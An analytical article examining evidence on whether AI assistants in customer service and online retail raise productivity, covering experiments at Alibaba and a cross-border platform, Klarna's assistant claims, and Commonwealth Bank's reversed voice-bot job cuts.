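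Later studies of AI that helps agents mostly find that beginners gain more, but they also show that faster agents don't always mean less work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 agents and over 250,000 chats. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22 percent faster, but they also sent more messages. For new agents, the suggestions were worth nearly five months of experience. Customers with repeat complaints were hardly any happier, because agents can't fix problems like recurring delivery failures by writing better messages. This company, too, gave agents the tool on many different dates. In their *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the researchers checked whether the timing was random by testing whether agents' characteristics predicted it.

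*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 150 phone agents at a European financial company in 2023. The AI analyzed every call so that trainers, who had previously picked three calls per agent, could give better feedback. It didn't talk to anyone or suggest replies. Two of the five teams started in May and July, and their calls became about a minute, or 9 percent, shorter. Newer agents improved by 17 percent and longer-serving ones by 7 percent, and customers were, if anything, slightly more satisfied.

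Yet these agents did not take more calls on an average day, only at busy times, because they can only answer the calls that come in. The 9 percent is a task-level gain, meaning time saved on one kind of task, before counting any effects on the rest of the firm. It raises output per paid hour only if the company schedules fewer agents or gives them other work to do in the time they save.

Neither study establishes whether faster service leads to fewer repeat contacts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, counted repeat contacts and found that they did not fall, even though chats became shorter.

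## Two online retail experiments that observed the customers

Alibaba recorded both sides of its support chats, so its experiment shows what customers did as well as what agents did. Ni, Wang and colleagues ran it on Taobao, the company's main Chinese shopping site, and describe it in *Generative AI in Action*. Customers there ask for help with refunds, returns, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees about 400,000 times a day. The chats average just under eight minutes, and are shorter and more routine than those at the software company. Alibaba's standard procedures determine what an agent may offer.

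In early 2024 Alibaba gave some of its customer service agents a generative AI assistant built on its own Qwen language models. During a chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The agent could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and the customer saw only what the agent sent.

### Access to the assistant and use of it

The experiment covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba picked 2,895 of them at random to get the assistant for four weeks. The researchers also had data from the previous four weeks, and the agents handled 2.56 million chats over the eight weeks. Random assignment avoids the main problem with the software company's rollout, where managers chose who got access first.

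On an average day, agents who had the assistant used one of its suggestions in 29 percent of their chats. About 18 percent of these agents never used one, and 6 percent used one in every chat.

This leaves two effects to estimate. The effect of access is the difference between all the agents who got the assistant and all those who didn't, whether or not they used it. The effect of use is the difference the assistant makes when an agent goes from never using it to using it in every chat. Comparing users with non-users would mislead here too, because newer agents and those with worse ratings used the assistant more. The researchers divide instead:

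effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use due to access

Access raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by about 25 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by 0.25 gives the effect of use, which is roughly four times as large. This calculation is valid only if access makes no difference to agents who ignore the suggestions. Ni and colleagues found no clear change in the results of agents who never used the assistant.

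| | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Chats followed by another about the same problem within three days | 38% | none | none |

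The effect of access is what Alibaba gained by giving agents the tool, about five seconds per chat. The effect of use suggests what Alibaba could gain if agents used the tool every time, but this estimate comes from agents who chose to use it, and the others may have had good reasons not to. The models behind the assistant are also nearly three years old.

Identifying the problem takes 36 of the 466 seconds, so a 28 percent cut there saves only 10 seconds. Agents often have to contact the seller or get approval for a solution, and better suggestions don't speed up either step.

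Agents with the assistant saved time but took no more chats per day than agents without it. The time saved by the phone agents at the European financial company didn't increase output either.

The 15 percent or so of customers who left a rating were happier, but customers came back to support just as often, probably because the assistant improved the conversation without giving agents any new way to fix the problem. An agent who couldn't approve a refund before still couldn't. A company that judged the assistant by ratings alone would have concluded that it solved more problems.

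### What customers did during the chat

When agents used the assistant, customers did less of the work. Their messages became about 9 percent shorter, and they sent about 11 percent fewer pictures, which customers often have to take or find as evidence. They also sent more short replies such as "yes" or "thank you". Agents sent more messages for each customer message but spent no more time typing, because the assistant had written some of the text.

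Here, some of the work of describing the problem moved from customers to software, whereas at the gas stations customers took over work from employees. Fewer pictures could also mean that agents were deciding with less evidence, but then more problems should have recurred, and on average they didn't.

### Customer time per resolved problem

A customer whose problem comes back has to spend time on another chat, and perhaps a third. If every chat has the same chance of leading to another, then

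customer time per resolved problem = time per chat ÷ (1 − repeat rate)

At 466 seconds per chat and a repeat rate of 38 percent, a customer needs 1.61 chats on average and spends about 751 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes, per resolved problem. If the assistant shortens each chat by 4.1 percent and the repeat rate stays the same, this falls to about 720 seconds. If the repeat rate instead rises by about 2.5 percentage points, to 40.5 percent, the total returns to 751 seconds and the customer saves no time.

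The estimated change in the repeat rate was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so an increase large enough to cancel a 4.1 percent saving is unlikely. But the saving is also uncertain and could be from less than 1 percent to about 8 percent. If the true saving is 1 percent, an increase of only 0.6 points in the repeat rate would cancel it.

The formula assumes that repeat chats are as long as first ones. If they took twice as long, a rise of 1.8 points would cancel the 4.1 percent saving. The formula also assumes that the repeat rate stays constant from one chat to the next, although a problem that has already come back once is probably harder than average. Finally, it treats a problem as solved if the customer doesn't return within three days, but some of those customers will have given up.

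Few companies publish a repeat contact rate, but the same arithmetic applies to any company. When the starting rate is lower, it takes a larger increase to cancel the same saving. At a repeat rate of 10 percent, it would take an increase of 3.7 points to cancel a 4.1 percent saving.

### Worse results among the best agents

The effects differed greatly between agents. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their pre-experiment ratings. In the bottom fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.8 points and shortened chats by 5.7 percent. In the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.3 points, did not shorten chats, and raised the repeat rate by 0.9 percentage points.

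Use raised the top fifth's repeat rate by 4.1 percentage points. From a starting rate of 38 percent, that increase would raise customer time per resolved problem by 7 percent, to about 804 seconds, even if chats stayed the same length.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these agents worked. Agents on Taobao usually have two or three chats open at once. When the top fifth used the assistant, they took 9 percent longer to reply and spent about 27 percent more time away in other chats, though the increase in time away could be due to chance. Most of the additional repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the end of a chat, as one would expect if customers were losing patience with a distracted agent.

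Other explanations fit the data less well. The top fifth had about the same mix of problems as everyone else, and the assistant's suggestions matched the final diagnosis about as often for them. The top fifth didn't rely on the assistant too heavily either, since they used it in 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the bottom fifth.

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the changes in ratings, though. With or without AI, an agent with unusually good ratings one month tends to get lower ratings the next, and an agent with unusually bad ratings tends to improve. Comparing top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't would remove this effect, but the published regressions seem to adjust only for each agent's own average, recent workload and customers, and whatever affected all agents on a given day. Some of the gain among the lowest-rated agents and the loss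 among the highest-rated may therefore have nothing to do with AI. This is less of a concern for the increase in repeat contacts, because the researchers didn't rank agents by repeat contacts.

### Time spent with the chatbot

Every customer in the experiment had already been through Taobao's chatbot, which looks up the order and offers a fixed set of solutions. Customers reach a human agent only if the chatbot fails to help them. Because customers went through the chatbot whether or not their agent had the assistant, the experiment can't measure how much of their time the chatbot saves or wastes.

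The 751 seconds don't include time spent with the chatbot. If each contact began with two minutes with the chatbot, which is a guess, customers would spend another 194 seconds per resolved problem, about six times what the assistant saves them. Customers whose problem the chatbot solved may have saved a lot of time, but they aren't in the data because they never reached an agent.

A failed chatbot can also affect the customer's next conversation with a human agent. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that in Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, customers who came from a chatbot and then got very fast replies suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood. Some of the speed that AI gives an agent may therefore not benefit these customers.

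### Seven experiments on sales

Other experiments in online retail measured how much customers bought. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, covers seven uses of AI that a large cross-border shopping platform tested in 2023 and 2024. The platform randomly assigned customers to a version with or without AI in six of the tests, and randomly assigned products in the seventh.

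| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Sample | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | 44,614 customers | Sales +16.3% |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, or none | 4.8 million customers | Sales +2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | Standard messages by people | 13.7 million customers | Sales +1.6%, could be chance |
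| Titles for Google ads | Titles by sellers | 1.2 million products | Sales −4.5%, could be chance |
| Contesting payment disputes | Outsourced staff | About 30,000 customers | 15% higher success rate |
| Translating support chats | Agents writing in English | About 200,000 customers | Satisfaction +5.2% |

The researchers had detailed data only for the first five. The last two results come from the platform's own analysts, without margins of error.

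The figure for marketing messages measures the effect of access, because only about 40 percent of the customers in the AI group received AI-written messages. If those customers were a random sample of the group, the effect of receiving one would be about 4 percent.

The 16.3 percent gain depends on a weak comparison. The platform kept its human agents for problems after a purchase, so customers with a question beforehand normally got no answer. In a further test against human agents, the chatbot sold 3.7 percent more, but the margin of error runs from about 6 percent less to 14 percent more, so the difference could easily be chance. The chatbot therefore roughly matched people at this job. That may matter more for productivity than the 16.3 percent gain, since it suggests the platform could answer these questions with far fewer staff hours. Chatbot and human agents together sold 11.5 percent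 more than human agents alone, but this result is statistically weaker.

The last two rows of the table aren't gains in output. When the platform's sellers win more payment disputes, they keep money that customers had asked their banks to return. Some of those customers were surely in the wrong, but the wins only transfer money between customers and sellers. The translation tool helped agents in the Philippines serve customers who don't speak English. Native speakers of those customers' languages would have cost about three times as much, so the tool, like the software company's assistant, makes it easier to use cheaper staff abroad.

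### Why the extra sales look like a pure gain

In the sales experiments, customers with and without AI saw the same prices, and the platform changed nothing else about the process. If sales rise while inputs stay the same, total factor productivity seems to rise by the same percentage. No staff hours moved to contractors or to another country.

Customers seem to have done no extra work either. Those with AI-rewritten searches looked at 1.5 percent fewer products before buying, although the difference could be due to chance. People who bought after seeing AI-written descriptions returned 3.9 percent fewer of their orders, and those who got the marketing messages returned 11.4 percent fewer. Returning a product takes time, so fewer returns benefit customers as well as the platform. The researchers tracked returns for a year, long enough to catch most bad purchases.

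But not all inputs stayed the same, because each additional sale needs another product, which someone has to make, pack and deliver. The relevant measure of a retailer's output here is therefore value added, not sales. In the chatbot experiment, sales per customer rose by about 27 cents, from $1.69 to $1.96. If goods and delivery cost, say, 80 cents for every dollar of sales, about 22 of the 27 cents go to suppliers and couriers, and value added rises by only about 5 cents.

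The cost of the AI also has to come out of those 5 cents. The researchers don't say how much it is, but they report that the platform's requests to its AI tools grew from 50 million a day in mid-2024 to more than a billion a day a year later. They take this growth as a sign that the returns cover the cost. That's plausible, though many companies have expanded their use of AI before knowing whether it was profitable.

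### Sales taken from other sellers

A customer who buys more from one shop may buy less from another. Suppose that $80 of every extra $100 spent on the platform would otherwise have been spent at other shops, so retail as a whole sells only $20 more. The other shops still have the same staff, at least for a while, so their sales per hour worked fall as the platform's rise. If they install similar AI, they may win back some of the $80, which would shrink the platform's gain.

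This isn't cost-shifting, since nobody outside the platform has taken over its work. But it causes a similar problem for anyone who adds up company reports, because the gain appears in one company's figures and the loss in another's.

Fang and colleagues tested one part of this by checking whether customers with AI bought less elsewhere on the same platform, for example products that weren't in the description experiment. They found no clear change, but couldn't publish the detailed results because the platform considers the data commercially sensitive. This result makes it less likely that one part of the platform took sales from another, but the test can't detect sales taken from other platforms or from ordinary shops. The researchers also had no data to show whether customers were buying things they would have bought a month later anyway.

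The extra sales came from more customers making a purchase, while the average amount each buyer spent hardly changed. In the chatbot experiment, customers were 21.7 percent more likely to buy. These may be purchases that would not otherwise have happened, or purchases that would have gone to a competitor. A customer who gets an answer about a jacket might otherwise have gone without one or bought it elsewhere.

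Over a year, most households can't spend much more than they earn, so a good part of the extra sales probably replaced other purchases. Customers may still be better off because they found a product that suits them better or found it faster. The lower return rates are some evidence for this. But that benefit is smaller than the increase in sales and much harder to measure.

A stronger test would track customers' spending everywhere, perhaps through bank-card records, and compare those who had the AI with those who didn't. It would have to run long enough to detect purchases that people had only brought forward. The experiments lasted between a day and two months.

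These doubts also apply to the study's estimate of the total benefit, which Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, puts at roughly $4.60 to $5 per customer a year. The researchers scaled the four positive sales effects up to a full year and added them, which assumes that the effects last and don't overlap. More than a quarter of the total comes from the chatbot, and the calculation assumes that a typical customer uses it once every two months. The chatbot experiment included only people who had asked a question, so it can't show how often other customers would use it.

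### From firm productivity to sales productivity

The researchers have since narrowed their claim. The paper still had "firm productivity" in its title in April 2026, but a later version has "sales productivity" instead. In that version, the researchers describe the results as short-run effects on sales. They acknowledge that the estimates leave out possible changes in labor and capital, among other things, and that some of the sales may have replaced others. Columbia Business School still describes the results as "true total factor productivity gains", on the grounds that prices, staffing and other inputs stayed fixed.

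The numbers barely changed. The chatbot still raised sales by 16.3 percent, and the total is still about $5 per customer. But the claim about who benefits became weaker. Columbia's account reports that smaller and newer sellers gained more than established ones, while the later version finds that most of the differences between sellers could be due to chance. The evidence that inexperienced shoppers gained more than experienced ones is stronger.

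## Klarna: an AI assistant in place of outsourced agents

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting online shoppers pay later, launched an AI assistant that answers customers itself instead of helping support agents do so. The company has since reported that the assistant does the work of hundreds of agents, and that company revenue per employee has more than tripled. Both claims may well be true, but the rise in revenue per employee isn't evidence that the assistant does the agents' work, because the agents weren't Klarna employees.

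### Announcements from 2024 to 2026

Klarna published the assistant's first results on February 27, 2024, a month after the launch, and OpenAI, whose technology powers the assistant, lists them. Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

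That August, Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna was aiming for about 2,000 employees. By December it had stopped hiring, and according to Fortune (2024) its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, won over the staff by promising them part of the gains through faster pay rises. The Information reported that Klarna, in the prospectus for its share offering, raised the claim to more than 800 agents and put its 2024 savings at $39 million.

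In May 2025 Klarna went back to hiring human agents, who were to work on demand. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that service quality had declined and customers were dissatisfied. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

In February 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1.24 million per employee, 3.6 times the figure for 2022. Its press release for the second quarter of 2026 gives neither revenue per employee nor a number of agents. In that release, Siemiatkowski measures progress in "transaction margin dollars", the revenue left after payment processing, credit losses and the cost of borrowing money to lend (Klarna, 2026).

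### Why the agents don't affect revenue per employee

Siemiatkowski has said that the agents the assistant replaced worked for outside suppliers. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes outsourced customer service workers as "not part of Klarna's workforce". If a supplier takes 700 agents off the Klarna contract, Klarna's revenue and number of employees stay the same, and so does its revenue per employee. Klarna pays the supplier less, so its spending on purchased services falls.

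A smaller bill raises value added per employee, but not by much. Even a saving of $60 million a year comes to about $21,000 for each of the 2,795 people Klarna employed at the end of 2025.

The growth in revenue per employee must therefore come from somewhere else. The table takes revenue and costs from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Staff numbers come from the annual report and the prospectus, as reported by Banking Dive, and the 2022 customer service cost comes from Fintech Takes. Revenue per employee for 2022 is Klarna's figure of $1.24 million divided by 3.6.

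| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at year-end | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 | 2,795 |
| Revenue | | $2,276m | $2,811m | $3,509m |
| Revenue per employee | $344,000 | $523,000 | $821,000 | $1,255,000 |
| Transaction margin per employee | | $249,000 | $356,000 | $443,000 |
| Customer service and operations cost | $287m | $240m | $203m | $207m |

From 2023 to 2025, revenue per employee rose 140 percent. Revenue grew 54 percent and staff numbers fell 36 percent, and each change accounts for about half of the rise.

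Much of the extra revenue came from lending. Interest income grew 84 percent over those two years, while credit losses and funding costs both more than doubled. A bank can raise its revenue per employee by lending more, since software can approve a large loan as easily as a small one. Transaction margin per employee, which subtracts the costs of lending, rose 78 percent, which is still a large gain but little more than half the increase in revenue per employee that Klarna advertised.

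The fall in staff numbers is harder to explain. In the prospectus, Klarna attributed it to a decision to cut headcount and use AI to work more efficiently. AI probably did help, since Klarna says 96 percent of its employees use it every day, according to Finextra, and some of them surely get more done. But staff numbers fell 21 percent in 2023, before the assistant existed, then 21 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2025, so the decline didn't speed up after the assistant's launch. Klarna shrank largely by not replacing people who left. In 2025, 740 employees left and the company filled fewer than a quarter of their jobs. A company may be able to leave jobs unfilled because it uses AI, because it has dropped projects, or because it had hired too many people.

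Outsourcing could have contributed too. If Klarna moved any of its own support jobs to suppliers in these years, that would have raised revenue per employee without eliminating the work. A shift to consultants doesn't explain the increase, because they made up 11 percent of the combined workforce at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

### Customer service cost per transaction

If the assistant replaced outsourced agents, the saving should appear in the cost of customer service and operations. That cost fell by $37 million in 2024, close to the $39 million Klarna claimed. However, as Fintech Takes points out, the decline began before the assistant launched, with a fall of $47 million in 2023.

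Klarna was also growing, so cost per transaction is a better measure than total cost. According to Finextra, Klarna said its cost per transaction fell 40 percent between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025. That period began about a year before the assistant launched, so the 40 percent includes savings that the assistant can't have caused.

For later periods, outsiders can make a rough calculation from the number of transactions per day in Klarna's company description and its press releases.

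| Period | Customer service and operations | Transactions per day | Cost per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | $200m | 3.0m | 18 cents |
| 2025 | $207m | 3.4m | 17 cents |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58m | 3.8m | 17 cents |

The last figure would be nearer 16 cents if the 3.8 million is an average for the whole year to June 2026. Either way, the cost per transaction has fallen only slightly since Klarna went back to hiring people. Total spending has started to rise again. According to Klarna, it was $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $58 million, up from $51 million. The increase could be due to more customers just as easily as to more agents.

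This is the figure that bears on the AI claim, though it has weaknesses. "Operations" covers more than answering customers. The income statement has no separate line for what Klarna pays for AI, so some of the assistant's cost may be counted under technology. Transactions are a poor proxy for customer problems, because someone who buys coffee with a Klarna card every morning adds many transactions but hardly any questions. The cost would also fall if Klarna switched to a supplier in a cheaper country.

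### What "the work of 700 agents" measures

A claim like this converts the AI's output into full-time equivalents:

equivalent agents = chats the AI handles × agent time per chat ÷ hours one agent works

Klarna's announcement doesn't include the agent time per conversation, but it can be estimated. If each agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. If every conversation had taken an agent the full 11 minutes that customers used to spend, the assistant would have been doing the work of more than 2,600 agents.

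So Klarna either assumed that an agent handles nearly four chats at once, or counted only some of the conversations as work an agent would have done. Either choice is reasonable, since chat agents serve several customers at a time and some conversations are trivial. On this evidence, the figure of 700 agents doesn't look inflated.

The figure of 700 agents depends on counting every closed chat as a solved problem. If one chat in five ends without an answer and the customer then goes to a human agent, the assistant has done the work of 560 agents, and those customers have had to explain their problem twice. Customers who give up also inflate the figure, and they are harder to detect because they never contact an agent.

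The claim also does not mean that 700 people lost their jobs. A supplier can move agents to another client, and because Klarna was growing, some of the 700 may be agents it would otherwise have had to add.

Klarna reported that the assistant did the work of more than 800 agents in its prospectus and 853 in November 2025, while its active customers increased from 93 million to 118 million during 2025. The assistant's workload seems to have grown much more slowly than the customer base. Customers may have needed less help, or human agents may have taken back a larger share of the contacts. It's also unclear whether the $60 million saving covers one year or the whole period since the launch. If it covers the whole period, only about $21 million came after 2024.

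### Satisfaction and repeat contacts

The 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries is hard to interpret as evidence of quality because it is a relative change without a starting level. Customers would need 14 percent fewer contacts per solved problem if the repeat contact rate fell from 40 to 30 percent, but only 1 percent fewer if it fell from 4 to 3 percent. The comparison may also be unfair to the human agents if the assistant mostly gets simple questions, such as when a refund will arrive.

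Klarna's reports of steady customer satisfaction are hard to reconcile with its decision in May 2025 to bring back human agents after quality had declined. In February 2024 it reported that the assistant matched human agents on satisfaction, and in its results for the first quarter of 2025 it still reported that satisfaction had held up. The average may have stayed the same because most questions are easy and the assistant answers them well, while the minority of customers with a disputed charge or a stolen account got worse service. Ratings can also miss failures altogether. On Taobao, AI raised customers' ratings of agents without reducing repeat contacts.

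Klarna has better data than it publishes. According to its annual report, the company surveys customers after they contact first-line support by phone or chat, asking how satisfied they were and whether support resolved their problem. The report's chapter on consumers describes these surveys but gives no scores.

### A real saving, or work passed on?

If the February 2024 figures are right, the assistant saved customers more time than it saved Klarna, which is the opposite of shifting costs onto them. Nine minutes saved on each of 2.3 million conversations is 345,000 hours a month, about three times the 112,000 hours of agents' work. Customers can also get help at night and in more than 35 languages, and the annual report says they can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant can't help. On this reading, Klarna cut human support too far and then corrected the mistake, at little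 cost per transaction so far.

The less favorable reading is that the assistant saved most customers a few minutes while others lost much more time. Suppose everyone spends 2 minutes with the assistant, and those who don't get an answer then need an 11-minute chat with a person. Customers save time on average unless the assistant fails at least 82 percent of the time, which is very unlikely. But if each customer it fails also loses an hour to waiting, searching and explaining the problem again, a failure rate of 13 percent cancels the saving. So the result depends less on how often the assistant fails than on how much time customers lose afterwards.

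Workers may also have taken on some of the cost. When agents work shifts, their employer pays them to wait between customers. An on-demand agent may be paid only while helping someone. If that agent is available for eight hours and busy for six, the company pays for a quarter fewer hours, but the agent has still given up eight. The two unpaid hours are a real saving only if the agent can make good use of them. This might suit a student who studies between chats, but not someone who needs a full day's pay. On-demand work also moves the risk of a quiet week from the company to the agent.

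If the on-demand agents are freelancers, they won't be counted in revenue per employee either. Siemiatkowski promised the faster pay rises to Klarna's own employees, so the people whose work the assistant replaced did not benefit from them.

For simple questions, the first reading seems more likely, because a quick answer saves everyone time. Klarna's return to human agents suggests that the second reading holds for at least some harder questions. Klarna has not published enough to show how the two balance out.

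The EU's sustainability reporting standards will eventually require companies to disclose more about workers who aren't employees and about suppliers' workers. For 2025 the EU let companies postpone parts of these disclosures, and Klarna left out those on non-employees and gave only a summary of those on suppliers' workers.

The most useful figure would be the hours that suppliers' agents and on-demand agents spent on Klarna's customers each year, including unpaid time when they had to be available. Klarna would also need to give the share of the assistant's chats that led to another contact by any channel, and the total time those customers spent before they got an answer or gave up. Klarna's claim would hold if agents' hours fell by about 112,000 a month and few customers had to come back. Most of the gain would disappear if the hours fell by much less, or if customers who came back typically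 lost an hour. Klarna probably has much of this information, since it reviews its suppliers' performance every week.

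## Commonwealth Bank: job cuts credited to a voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Within a month it reversed the decision and apologized. The bank's employees could see how busy the phones were, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal. By contrast, only Klarna has the figures behind its claims about its assistant, so outsiders can do little more than check whether those claims are consistent.

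### From announcement to apology

The bot went live in June 2025 on the bank's line for incoming calls. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers needed and passed them to a specialist where necessary. The bank said automating simple queries left staff more time for difficult ones.

American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in late July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot. The bank's reason was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, a figure that Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* attributes to the union's account of what the bank had said.

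Union members who worked on the phones disagreed. They said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The bank wouldn't share its call volumes, so the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal.

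News broke on August 21, four days before the next hearing, that the bank had reversed the job cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could stay in their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

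A company has little reason to admit this unless it's true, so the union was probably right about the calls. But the bank never said the bot had failed, and it published no call counts.

### How many jobs are 2,000 calls?

Even if the bot did take 2,000 calls a week, that's too few to explain 45 jobs. At Australia's standard 38-hour week, 45 full-time agents are paid for 1,710 hours. Each agent would take about nine of those calls a day.

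Suppose a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, and agents are busy for 70 percent of their paid time. Then 2,000 calls take about 476 paid hours, or 12 to 13 full-time jobs. To reach 45 jobs, the average call would have to take 36 minutes, which seems very long for the simple queries a bot can handle.

The bank may also have expected the bot to shorten the calls that agents still take, by finding out what a caller wants before an agent picks up. Information Age puts the bank's contact center staff at 2,400, so saving 2 percent of their time would free 48 jobs. That would have been a better argument for the cuts than the one the union reports hearing.

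### Calls avoided and problems solved

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose agents took 50,000 calls a week before the bot, and customers then started making 55,000. If the bot handled 2,000 of those, agents still had to take 53,000. Agents would have taken fewer calls than they would have without the bot, but the bank would still have needed more agents than before.

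As with Klarna's closed chats, a call that ends with the bot doesn't always solve the caller's problem. If 500 of the 2,000 callers ring back to reach a person, the bot has saved agents only 1,500 calls, though the bank could still report 2,000. A bad bot can increase the total number of calls.

The bank has published no repeat contact rate for the bot, so outsiders can't tell how often it solved callers' problems. Some evidence suggests that customers benefited from the bank's other AI tools. American Banker reports that the bank credited its AI messaging app with cutting call center waits by 40 percent, though overtime also shortens waits.

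Overtime can also make a staff cut look like a productivity gain. If a team of 100 agents loses ten people and the other 90 each work about four extra hours a week, the team takes as many calls as before in the same total hours. Calls per agent rise by 11 percent, but calls per hour don't change. When team leaders answer phones, the figures for agents can look even better, because the leaders are doing part of the agents' work.

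| Record | What it tests | Public evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach agents | Whether the bank needs fewer agents | Staff reported an increase, and the bank conceded that workloads had risen |
| Overtime and team leaders' time on the phones | Whether the remaining staff can cope | Staff reported both |
| Repeat calls | Whether the bot solves problems | None |
| Staff and job advertisements by country | Whether the work has moved | Rapid growth in India, but no proven link to the 45 jobs |

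### Similar jobs in India

The last row concerns a separate dispute. In June 2025 the bank announced 283 job cuts in technology and retail banking services while advertising jobs at CBA India, its Indian subsidiary. According to the Finance Sector Union's *'A shameful act'*, almost 70 of these advertisements had the same titles as jobs the bank had recently cut in Australia. HR Leader reports that the bank denied replacing Australian jobs with Indian ones.

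The union also took this dispute to the Fair Work Commission, which directed the bank to review the cuts. Robbie (2025) reports in *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’* that the review tied two of the 283 jobs to India. The bank described both as product owners, people who decide what a software team should build next, and said that most of their teams and work were already in India. It maintained that it no longer needed the two jobs, but the union considers them offshored. The bank also withdrew 30 advertisements for jobs in India.

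The number of jobs that moved is probably higher than the bank's count of two and lower than the union's 70. The union's count relies on matching job titles, but "software engineer" covers many kinds of work, and a growing bank may need engineers in both countries. The bank had an interest in finding few cases and could limit its review to direct replacements.

According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*, CBA India grew from 5,630 to 6,788 employees in a year. The increase of 1,158 is about four times the 283 jobs cut. A company that expands abroad this fast can move a lot of work there even if no new job replaces a particular old one.

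Commonwealth Bank cited AI for job cuts while it was hiring abroad. Its spokesperson linked the 45 job cuts to its investment in technology, including AI, and the Indian staff numbers come from figures the bank has reported since 2022. But the public evidence doesn't show that any of the 45 jobs went to India. The closest link is that the same round of 90 cuts included customer messaging specialists. CBA India also employs people in that role, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*.

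Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank announced 176 more cuts in technology and engineering in July 2026, and that it denied the union's accusation that it was readvertising similar jobs in India. By September the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year. The bank replied that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other jobs within the company.

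That November a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks to explain their AI and offshore job cuts. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) cites a union estimate that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs had disappeared in two years, many of them offshored or replaced by AI. The estimate doesn't separate jobs lost to offshoring from jobs lost to AI, which is hard to do.

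### A test for relocation

The best way to tell AI productivity gains from shifted costs is to compare the jobs a company cut with the jobs added elsewhere, including at its suppliers. Suppose a bank has 300 engineers in Australia and 100 in India. It cuts 100 jobs in Australia and credits AI, while the Indian team grows to 180. The workload and everyone's hours stay the same, and the bank has 20 fewer engineers in total.

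| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Australia | 300 | 200 | −33% |
| Engineers in India | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| All engineers | 400 | 380 | −5% |

Of the 100 jobs cut, 80 moved and 20 disappeared. AI could have saved at most 5 percent of the labor, even though a third of the Australian jobs are gone.

If the workload grew by 10 percent over the same period, the bank would have needed 440 engineers at the old output per engineer, so it would have saved the work of 60. Some of the new jobs in India would then be due to growth. Ignoring that growth would make the bank look worse than it is.

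The comparison has to group jobs by what people do, because titles are easy to change. It should start perhaps a year before the cuts, since a company may hire the new team first and have the old one train it. It also has to include contractors' hours. Job advertisements are a useful warning sign, but they don't show whether the company hired anyone. The 30 withdrawn advertisements at CBA India could mean that the bank stopped moving those jobs, or only that it wanted to avoid bad publicity.

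The test can't always separate AI from offshoring, since a job may move abroad because AI has improved the English of the agents there.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The union accused Commonwealth Bank of dressing up job cuts as innovation. Crediting AI for job cuts or automation that have another cause is called AI-washing. The bank's reversal is consistent with that accusation, but also with an honest mistake about how many calls to expect. Klarna's return to human agents has the same two possible explanations.

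The best-known count of layoffs by cause comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and groups them by the reasons employers give. The totals below come from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), and the AI figures come from *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

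| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
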